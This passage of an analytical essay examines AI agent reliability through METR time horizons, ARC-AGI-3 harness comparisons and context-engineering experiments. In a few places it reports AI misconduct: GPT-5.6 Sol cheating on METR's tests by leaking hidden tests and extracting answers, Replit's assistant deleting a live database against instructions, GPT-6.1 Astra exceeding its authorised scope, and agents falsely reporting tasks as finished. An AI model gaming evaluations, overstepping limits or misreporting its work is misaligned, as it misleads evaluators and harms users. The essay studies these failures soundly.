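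### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures capability differently, and its results look more favorable to scaling. Its researchers time skilled people on software tasks, run each model six times on every task, and fit a curve that predicts the model's success from the human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the predicted chance is 80%. These horizons measure the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long it can work on its own.

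On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 4 hours 50 minutes at 50% success (AXRP podcast, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026). At 80% success, METR put it at only 27 minutes.

That gap is larger than simple wear and tear would produce. Suppose a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute's worth of work. If it succeeds half the time at 290 minutes, its 80% horizon would be

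290 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 93 minutes.

METR's curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so for a task of length *t* it has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where *h* is the 50% horizon. With *h* = 290 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, β comes to about 0.58, which makes the curve very flat.

| Task length | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
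| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 4 hours 50 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 32% | 43% |

Opus 4.5 did worse on short tasks and better on long ones than a constant failure rate would predict. LeCun's argument that agents must drift off course assumes a roughly constant rate, and these results are evidence against that assumption. The model failed some half-hour tasks but completed some very long ones, so length only partly explains how hard a task was for it.

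METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* helps to explain why. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed tasks half the time, its average success rate would be 50%, its outcome consistency 0.67, and its chance of five successes in five runs 34%. An agent with an even chance on every task would also average 50%, but its outcome consistency would be 0 and its chance of five successes only 3%. So a 50% horizon doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on each task.

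METR has found very similar trends at 50% and 80% success, and expects the same at higher success rates. This counts in favour of scale, because it suggests that models eventually become reliable at tasks they now do unreliably. For Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon was nearly 11 times the 80% horizon, a gap of about 3.4 doublings. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a four-month doubling time for the original chart. At that pace, a task of nearly five hours would go from 50% to 80% success in about 14 months. The best 80% horizon would also have grown about eightfold during 2026, though METR's recent measurements are too uncertain to confirm that.

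METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Estimating one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The two curves above show how much the estimate would depend on the method. For Opus 4.5, assuming a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while the logistic curve gives about 7 seconds. Neither estimate is very trustworthy, and a shop that needs 99.9% reliability has no good forecast.

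### Where the measurements run out

METR's tasks are no longer hard enough to measure the newest models precisely. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 models, and most of the new estimates fell within its earlier ranges of uncertainty. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 the next month, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate for it of 12 hours at 50% success, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Rein, a METR researcher, said of such results that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

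Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, and METR now warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long. An 80% horizon is shorter than a 50% one, so it should reach that length later, but METR derives both from the same fitted curve.

Cheating makes time horizons harder to measure. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its usual harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The Decoder reports that Sol's 50% time horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counts these attempts. METR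 considers none of these values a sound measure.

Success rates and time horizons aren't designed to show this kind of reliability failure. A model that games a test could score as highly capable and perfectly consistent. OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's account before publication, but the account is unflattering to OpenAI, which makes it easier to believe.

Another limit, which longer tasks won't remove, is that METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, so that a person with little background can do them. It compares its two-hour tasks with two hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer, not by someone who knows the project. Such tasks leave out things like the shop's old policy, its customers' histories and the exception in March. Time horizons therefore show how fast models improve once somebody has supplied the context, but they are little evidence of whether an agent will find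 it.

### Results closer to real work

METR has begun to address part of this in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November. Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that models remain weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, of the Princeton study, said he wasn't surprised.

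This is probably because developers can run reinforcement learning far more easily on code and mathematics, where software can check the answer, than on work whose quality is hard to define. If so, capability will keep rising fastest on tasks where reliability is easiest to test.

The best model scored 12% on *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark of professional work in 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law and biology. The research firm SemiAnalysis chose fields where it expects advanced AI to earn the most and wanted a test that would be hard for the best models, so the score is a poor guide to how agents do on routine office work. Because the score is an average, it also can't show whether a model solves the same few tasks each time.

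The technology writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares projections from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google have released on their own use of AI, and concludes that the tasks agents complete at 80% success in real research are far shorter than the projections imply. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters had expected.

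Naam is right that work inside a company is messier than a benchmark, but part of his comparison relies on METR time horizons that he extrapolates from other capability scores. The mismatch with real work could come from a bad extrapolation, from tasks that need context METR's tasks don't, or from models being less reliable outside tests. Only the last would be evidence that reliability lags, and his data can't separate the three.

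### Which failures context would fix

Better facts would prevent some of the failures discussed in this debate, namely those about context or time, but others would happen even if the agent had perfect information.

| Failure | Does it concern context or time? |
|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled | Yes, both. The airline's policy ruled out claims after travel |
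| Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database against instructions | No. It had been told the rule and broke it anyway |
| An agent refunds the wrong amount | Sometimes. It may have read the wrong record or made a mistake in arithmetic |
| An agent gives a different answer when a customer rewords a request | No |
| An agent succeeds on one run and fails on an identical one | Usually no |
| GPT-5.6 Sol exploited METR's test environment | No |

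Rabanser and colleagues describe a real case like the refund example. An Air Canada customer bought a full-price ticket to a family funeral because the airline's chatbot said he could apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay damages. Knowing the date alone would not have prevented the error, because the chatbot had the rule wrong.

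The "usually" in the fifth row matters because an agent that has to search can be inconsistent when its context varies. In the invented values from the earlier accuracy formula, the large model found the current policy 90% of the time and the small one 50%. For the coffee machine, an agent that misses the new policy will always be wrong, because its best guess is the old rule.

| Agent | Right on one run | Right on all five runs |
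|---|---|---|
| Small model that has to search | 47.5% | 2% |
| Large model that has to search | 89.1% | 56% |
| Small model with the policy in its prompt | 95% | 77% |
| Large model with the policy in its prompt | 99% | 95% |

If the runs are independent, scaling up takes the searching agent from almost no chance of succeeding on all five runs to a better than even chance. Putting the policy in the small model's prompt helps more than scaling up, and doing both helps most. In this case, the search could cause much of the unreliability that the shop would attribute to the model.

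Better context would help less with an agent that oversteps its instructions. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. The Princeton group would class this as a failure of safety, which their overall score leaves out.

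OpenAI therefore held back a newer model for reasons unrelated to how many tasks it can complete. Repeating the limits might help if the model had overlooked them, as agents do with rules buried in a long input. But if it understood the limits and crossed them to finish the job, more context would change nothing, and a more capable model could cross them more effectively. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that companies set minimum standards for consistency and safety before they let an agent work unsupervised. OpenAI appears to have applied something like the safety standard to GPT-6.1 Astra.

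## Whether progress comes from the model or from the system around it

Suppose the shop replaces its small model with a larger one, connects the agent to the customer records and lets it reason longer, all in the same week. The agent makes fewer mistakes with refunds, but the shop can't tell which of the three changes was worth paying for. Readers of published agent results often have the same problem, because companies tend to release a new model together with a new harness and new effort settings.

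### Changing one thing at a time

Qiu proposes assigning credit by holding two of his three budgets (training, computation per answer and context infrastructure) fixed and varying the third. To measure what a larger model adds, the shop would give both models the same records, tools and limit on reasoning. To measure what better access to the records adds, it would run one model at one effort setting and change only the access. If a change affects several budgets, Qiu wants the tester to report all of them instead of crediting one.

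Models could do almost none of the bank tasks in *τ-Knowledge* without the documents, but this doesn't measure what infrastructure is worth, because a bank already has documents and has to decide whether to pay for better search. Qiu points out that measuring the value of better search means testing several levels of retrieval with the same model and the same reasoning.

Even a careful experiment can leave more than one way to divide the credit between the model and the system. In the invented refund figures, a small model that had to search for the policy was right 82.5% of the time, and a large model with the policy in its prompt was right 99% of the time. How much of the 16.5-point difference is credited to the larger model, and how much to putting the policy in the prompt, depends on which change is made first.

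| Order of the changes | Points from the larger model | Points from putting the policy in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model first | 13.6 | 2.9 |
| Policy in the prompt first | 4.0 | 12.5 |
| Average of the two | 8.8 | 7.7 |

Qiu suggests this kind of averaging for dividing credit among separate pieces of context. It divides the credit fairly but is a poor guide to spending, because a team that already has the large model will gain 2.9 points from the prompt, whatever the average is.

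The table needs all four scores, and announcements of new agents usually give one or two.

### The same games in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, is one of the few benchmarks that let outsiders separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. An agent plays turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so it has to learn what the controls do and how to win by playing. People can solve all the games. The score rewards agents for using few actions compared with human testers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

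When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%, as The Decoder reported. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses.

The Standard harness is a minimal interface that works the same way for every company's model. It supplies all the information an agent needs to solve a game, but the model has to write down anything it carries forward to later moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the context management that the model's maker designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long histories.

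OpenAI had explained in July why this makes such a difference. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens. The weights were the same in both runs. OpenAI sells the service that offers these settings. It reports only their combined effect, so its test can't show which one mattered more.

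ARC Prize also ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness, so its results vary the computation per answer as well.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Approximate Standard cost | Approximate Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
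| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Raising reasoning effort from low to max added 45 points in the Standard harness but less than one point with the adapter. The extra reasoning evidently made up for some of the reasoning that the Standard harness had discarded, and helped little once the agent could keep it. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens. Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little, which may be due to chance because ARC Prize runs each test only once.

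ARC Prize uses the Standard result to compare companies' models because the test conditions are the same for all of them. It also thinks a system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games using only its own notes. The Decoder's launch report gives another reason to prefer the Standard result. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game it played with a hand-made harness but 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the high score measured the skill of the people who wrote the harness.

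The adapter is different, because OpenAI didn't design retained reasoning for these games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, allows general settings that any customer can use but rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. He concedes that different settings for different companies may not be quite fair, but accepts this if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. For a shop choosing an agent, the adapter score is probably more useful, since the shop would use the maker's settings too.

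### How much of the rise belongs to the model

A comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread after Astra's release. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage had made the comparison without saying that the scores came from different harnesses. Replacing Sol with Astra in the Standard harness accounts for 54.9 points of the 92.1-point gap, and switching Astra to the adapter accounts for the other 37.2.

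Dividing the credit in the opposite order requires Sol's adapter score on the same games. The nearest figure is the 38.3% that OpenAI measured on the public set. If Sol had scored the same on the official set, changing the harness would have added 30.5 points and the newer model 61.6. In either order, the newer model gets between 60% and 67% of the credit. The estimate is rough because Sol's standard scores on the two sets differed by 5.5 points.

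Scores under the minimal setup alone clearly show that models improved. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for Sol. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2%, and Astra doubled that within weeks. Some of these scores may not be strictly comparable, because ARC Prize and OpenAI disagreed over whether the official test of Sol had used an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's models already had.

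Astra's notes also suggest that part of a harness's work is moving into the model. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a shorthand for each game. In one game, it wrote "retract10 to2" as a plan to shorten a mechanism drawn in colour 10. In a separate test where Astra could also run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, added others for fighting and for predicting moving guards, and then wrote one to check its predictions against the game. People who want agents to have a world model could reasonably count these programs as small world models that Astra built when it needed them.

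The harness still mattered a great deal in later results. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports Standard scores of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a spread of 31 points. With an adapter that uses their makers' context management, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% and Argon 97.5%. ARC Prize's results table lists 97.72% for Fable 5.2, probably also with the adapter, because the table's entries for the other two models match their adapter scores. With the adapter, the choice among these three models hardly matters on this benchmark.

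The 37.2 points don't cleanly separate the model's contribution from the harness's. OpenAI says it trains its models with their earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the Standard harness removes reasoning that Astra learned to rely on. Some of the 37.2 points therefore reflect a mismatch between the harness and the training. Qiu's rule requires the tester to hold the model fixed, but a model trained for one harness doesn't perform equally well in another.

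The games also contain no private records, and their rules don't change overnight. The adapter helps an agent remember what it has seen and worked out, but it couldn't supply a private record, such as one showing that a customer used her goodwill exception in March.

### Changing the system around one model

Keeping earlier observations also helps much weaker models use computers. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents*, Lee and Choi (2026) tested four open models of 7 to 30 billion parameters on 361 tasks from OSWorld, the test of computer skills that Amodei mentioned to Patel. The agents saw only screenshots. Given only the current one, they succeeded on about 18% of tasks on average, and many repeated the same click because they couldn't see that it had already worked. Adding one earlier screenshot raised the average above 25%. The average peaked at 28.56% with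 four earlier screenshots and fell to 27.16% with eight.

Lee and Choi then raised the limit on steps from 15 to 100. The cost rose steadily, but success mostly stayed flat. The Qwen3 models gained a little between 15 and 50 steps and almost nothing after that. With a higher limit, fewer runs ended because the agent ran out of steps, but more ended with the agent wrongly reporting that it had finished. This could be worse for the shop, because a refund wrongly reported as paid leaves the queue, where an unfinished one would have stayed.

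Lee and Choi also split the agent in two, with one model planning and another carrying out the plan. Success fell and costs rose, partly because the planner often wrote its instructions in a format that the other model couldn't read. Having the planner write several plans and pick one recovered some of the loss but used substantially more tokens. All these results come from small models, and Lee and Choi note that extra computation has improved stronger agents.

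Retrieving facts has a better record as a substitute for model size. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, some smaller models with a searchable store of text beat larger models without one, and Qiu adds that performance kept improving as the store grew. This comes close to meeting Qiu's rule, since both groups of models used the same training computation. But the models with the store also have to search it for every question, and Qiu notes that the resources needed for search and storage determine how far one budget can replace the other.

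The size of that cost depends on how often people use the system. If a larger model cost an extra $10 million to train, and searching added a fifth of a cent to each question, the search would be cheaper up to

$10,000,000 ÷ $0.002 = 5 billion questions.

These figures are invented, but they show why a company that trains models for the whole world might choose differently from a shop. The shop doesn't pay for the training directly, and it needs the search anyway because its records can't be in the model's weights.

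Results from EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark by the software company ServiceNow, are harder to classify. Agents work in a simulated business with 164 database tables and 512 tools. According to Cognizant (2026), a consultancy that helps businesses set up agents, the best model succeeded on 37.4% of tasks, and giving agents a plan written by a person raised their scores by 14 to 35 points. Even with the largest gain, the best model would still have failed more than a quarter of the tasks.

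Qiu's rule credits those points to context, since only the input changed. But a more capable model might write an equally good plan from the same tables, whereas no model could infer a fact like the March exception. Cognizant concludes that the agents lacked planning ability, not tools or information. This is plausible, though people who write plans for a business probably also include what they know about it, such as which table is out of date. Testers could separate the effect of planning from that of added information by having a stronger model write the plan from exactly what the agent can see. If its plan helped as much as the person's, the agents were short of reasoning. If it helped much less, the person had added facts.

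The rule identifies whether a better model or a better system produced a gain, but not whether the other could have produced the same gain. Someone choosing between them needs to know both.

Some changes to the system mainly affect cost. Cognizant reports that Databricks, a data company, ran the same model in two harnesses on its own code and got the same quality, but the cost per task differed by more than a factor of two. A leaderboard that lists only success rates would not show this difference.

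### Which aids lose their value

A shop that pays for infrastructure today also wants to know whether it will still need that infrastructure in two years. Qiu forecasts that as models grow, the shop will need less help selecting and presenting information, but no less help acquiring and storing it.

The earlier accuracy formula produces the same split. Reliable access to the policy is worth *u* − *b*, the agent's chance of being right with the policy minus its chance without it. If the agent can already search and finds the policy with probability *q*, putting the policy in the prompt adds only

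(1 − q)(u − b).

With the invented values, access helps the large model slightly more than the small one. Selecting the policy for the agent, which saves it the search, adds 12.5 points for the small model but only 2.9 for the large one. As *q* approaches 1, the benefit of selecting the policy falls to zero, while the benefit of access keeps rising with *u*. This forecast depends on *q* approaching 1, which defenders of scaling expect.

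The parts that developers have removed mostly fit this pattern. Anthropic cut general rules from Claude Code's prompt but kept facts about the user's project, and Vercel cut most of its agent's tools but presumably kept the agent's access to the code. The date warning that one DeepSeek model needed would not have helped its successor. Anthropic also stopped using restarts with a written handover, which fits less well because a handover stores information for later. But the restarts had compensated for one model's bad habit, and Anthropic's agents still needed a summary of their history.

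These accounts are weaker evidence than they look. A company has more reason to publish that its product became simpler and faster than that it deleted a component and had to put it back. Most of the accounts also lack a test of the new model in both the old and the new harness, which would show whether the deleted part had become useless.

A function can also disappear from a developer's code without moving into the model's weights. When a developer passes OpenAI's service the identifier of the previous response, the service keeps the reasoning automatically. The shop could then delete its own code for carrying reasoning between steps, which would look as if the model had absorbed part of the harness. In Qiu's accounting, the spending on context would have moved from the shop to OpenAI. But neither the shop nor ARC Prize can read the hidden reasoning to find out why an agent paid cash.

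On ARC-AGI-3, preserving earlier work continued to help as models improved. It added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, then 37.2 for GPT-6 Astra and 29.7 for GPT-6.2 Astra on the official games. The last gain was smaller only because the score reached the maximum. Among outside entrants, according to Faisal, the best-paper prize went to a method that gives a model a complete history of what it saw and did and lets it search that history with code. Storing everything and letting the model select what it needs is consistent with Qiu's forecast.

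### Breunig's case for permanent work

Breunig, who is editing a handbook on context engineering (the work of assembling what a model sees), has had to defend the more doubtful half of the forecast. In June 2025 his publisher asked how anyone could know that the subject wouldn't be obsolete within weeks. He replied that giving clear, consistent instructions without noise will be difficult no matter how good AI becomes, since people are generally intelligent and still struggle to explain to each other what they want.

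This is a good argument about instructions. If the shop's owner hasn't decided whether a damaged machine counts as a return, no model can read the decision from the records. In Qiu's terms this is closer to a failure of acquisition, because the information is out of the agent's reach or doesn't exist yet. *τ^τ-Bench* has a similar case, in which the rules are in the client's head.

Other problems on Breunig's list depend more on the model. Besides the poisoning that sent Gemini looking for tea, he describes distraction, in which a model focuses so much on a long context that it neglects what it learned in training. He also describes confusion, in which irrelevant material influences the answer, and clash, in which tools, instructions and other information contradict each other. Breunig turns off memory in ChatGPT and Claude because the models mix up their notes on his work with their notes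 on a project with his son.

Qiu's forecast implies that stronger models should get better at ignoring the son's project while answering a question about work. Breunig expects the difficulties to continue in new forms, because developers unintentionally create new problems when they train models for new abilities. The evidence on long inputs partly supports him, since newer models nearly always find one planted sentence but still do badly when a task combines many facts. His analogy with people is less persuasive, because a competent human assistant rarely confuses an employer's business with a child's school project, and a model might reach that standard too. He also has a book and a startup in this field, which is a reason to look for independent tests.

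Breunig's argument shows that somebody will always have to tell the agent what the business wants, but not that doing so will always require special software. A manager can tell an agent how to handle refunds by writing one clear page, without any new infrastructure.

### An experiment that would decide it

Qiu accepts that there would be no reason to treat context infrastructure as a separate program if controlled experiments found that more spending on it brought no further gain, with the model and the computation per answer held constant. Taken literally, this condition is nearly impossible to meet, because as long as the shop has one private fact that changes an answer, connecting the agent to it will bring a gain. The interesting question is whether anything beyond a basic connection still brings gains as models improve.

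Qiu proposes that testers fix the tasks, the model version, the method of judging answers and all three budgets in advance, then vary one part of the infrastructure at several levels of spending and publish a curve of usefulness against cost. For refunds, this would extend the earlier comparison between a plain harness and a purpose-built one to four conditions, with three successive models from one developer.

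| Condition | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| No access | The customer's message and today's date |
| Basic access | The same, with a plain search tool and read access to all records |
| Purpose-built system | The best available memory, search and presentation of the same records |
| Perfect selection | Exactly the facts that the case requires, in the prompt |

The testers should invent the shops and choose each shop's refund rule at random, so that neither memorisation nor general knowledge about shops helps a model. They should cap the tokens per case so that a system that searches more doesn't also get more computation. Because a developer may have trained its models for a particular harness, they should also repeat the basic condition with the developer's own context settings, as ARC Prize does.

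The main question is whether the purpose-built system's lead over basic access lasts or shrinks from one model to the next, as defenders of scaling expect. Either way, the difference between basic access and no access should remain large, and any errors that remain under perfect selection come from the model. If the testers include both cases that need one record and cases that need twenty, the experiment would also show whether the lead shrinks only where facts are easy to find.

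It wouldn't be especially expensive, but it would need many cases. With 1,000 cases per condition and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of one score is about 1.6 points. Comparing the system's lead between two models combines four such scores, so the standard error of the change is about

2 × 1.6 = 3.2 points.

The experiment could not reliably detect a change in the lead smaller than about 6 points. Running the same cases in every condition would make it somewhat more sensitive. Testing three models in four conditions takes 12,000 runs, far fewer than the 202,290 in the study of hazards around agents.

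*τ-Knowledge* offers a cheaper start because it already reports results for some of these conditions. Opus 4.5 scored 15 points higher with the necessary documents in its prompt than when it had to search for them. Qwen3.8 Max has since scored 51.3% while searching for itself, and testers could run it again with the necessary documents supplied. If it scored about 55%, better search could prevent few of its failures, and the bank should wait for a better model. If it scored 80%, more than half of its failures would come from searching for documents, and the bank would have good reason to pay for a better system now.
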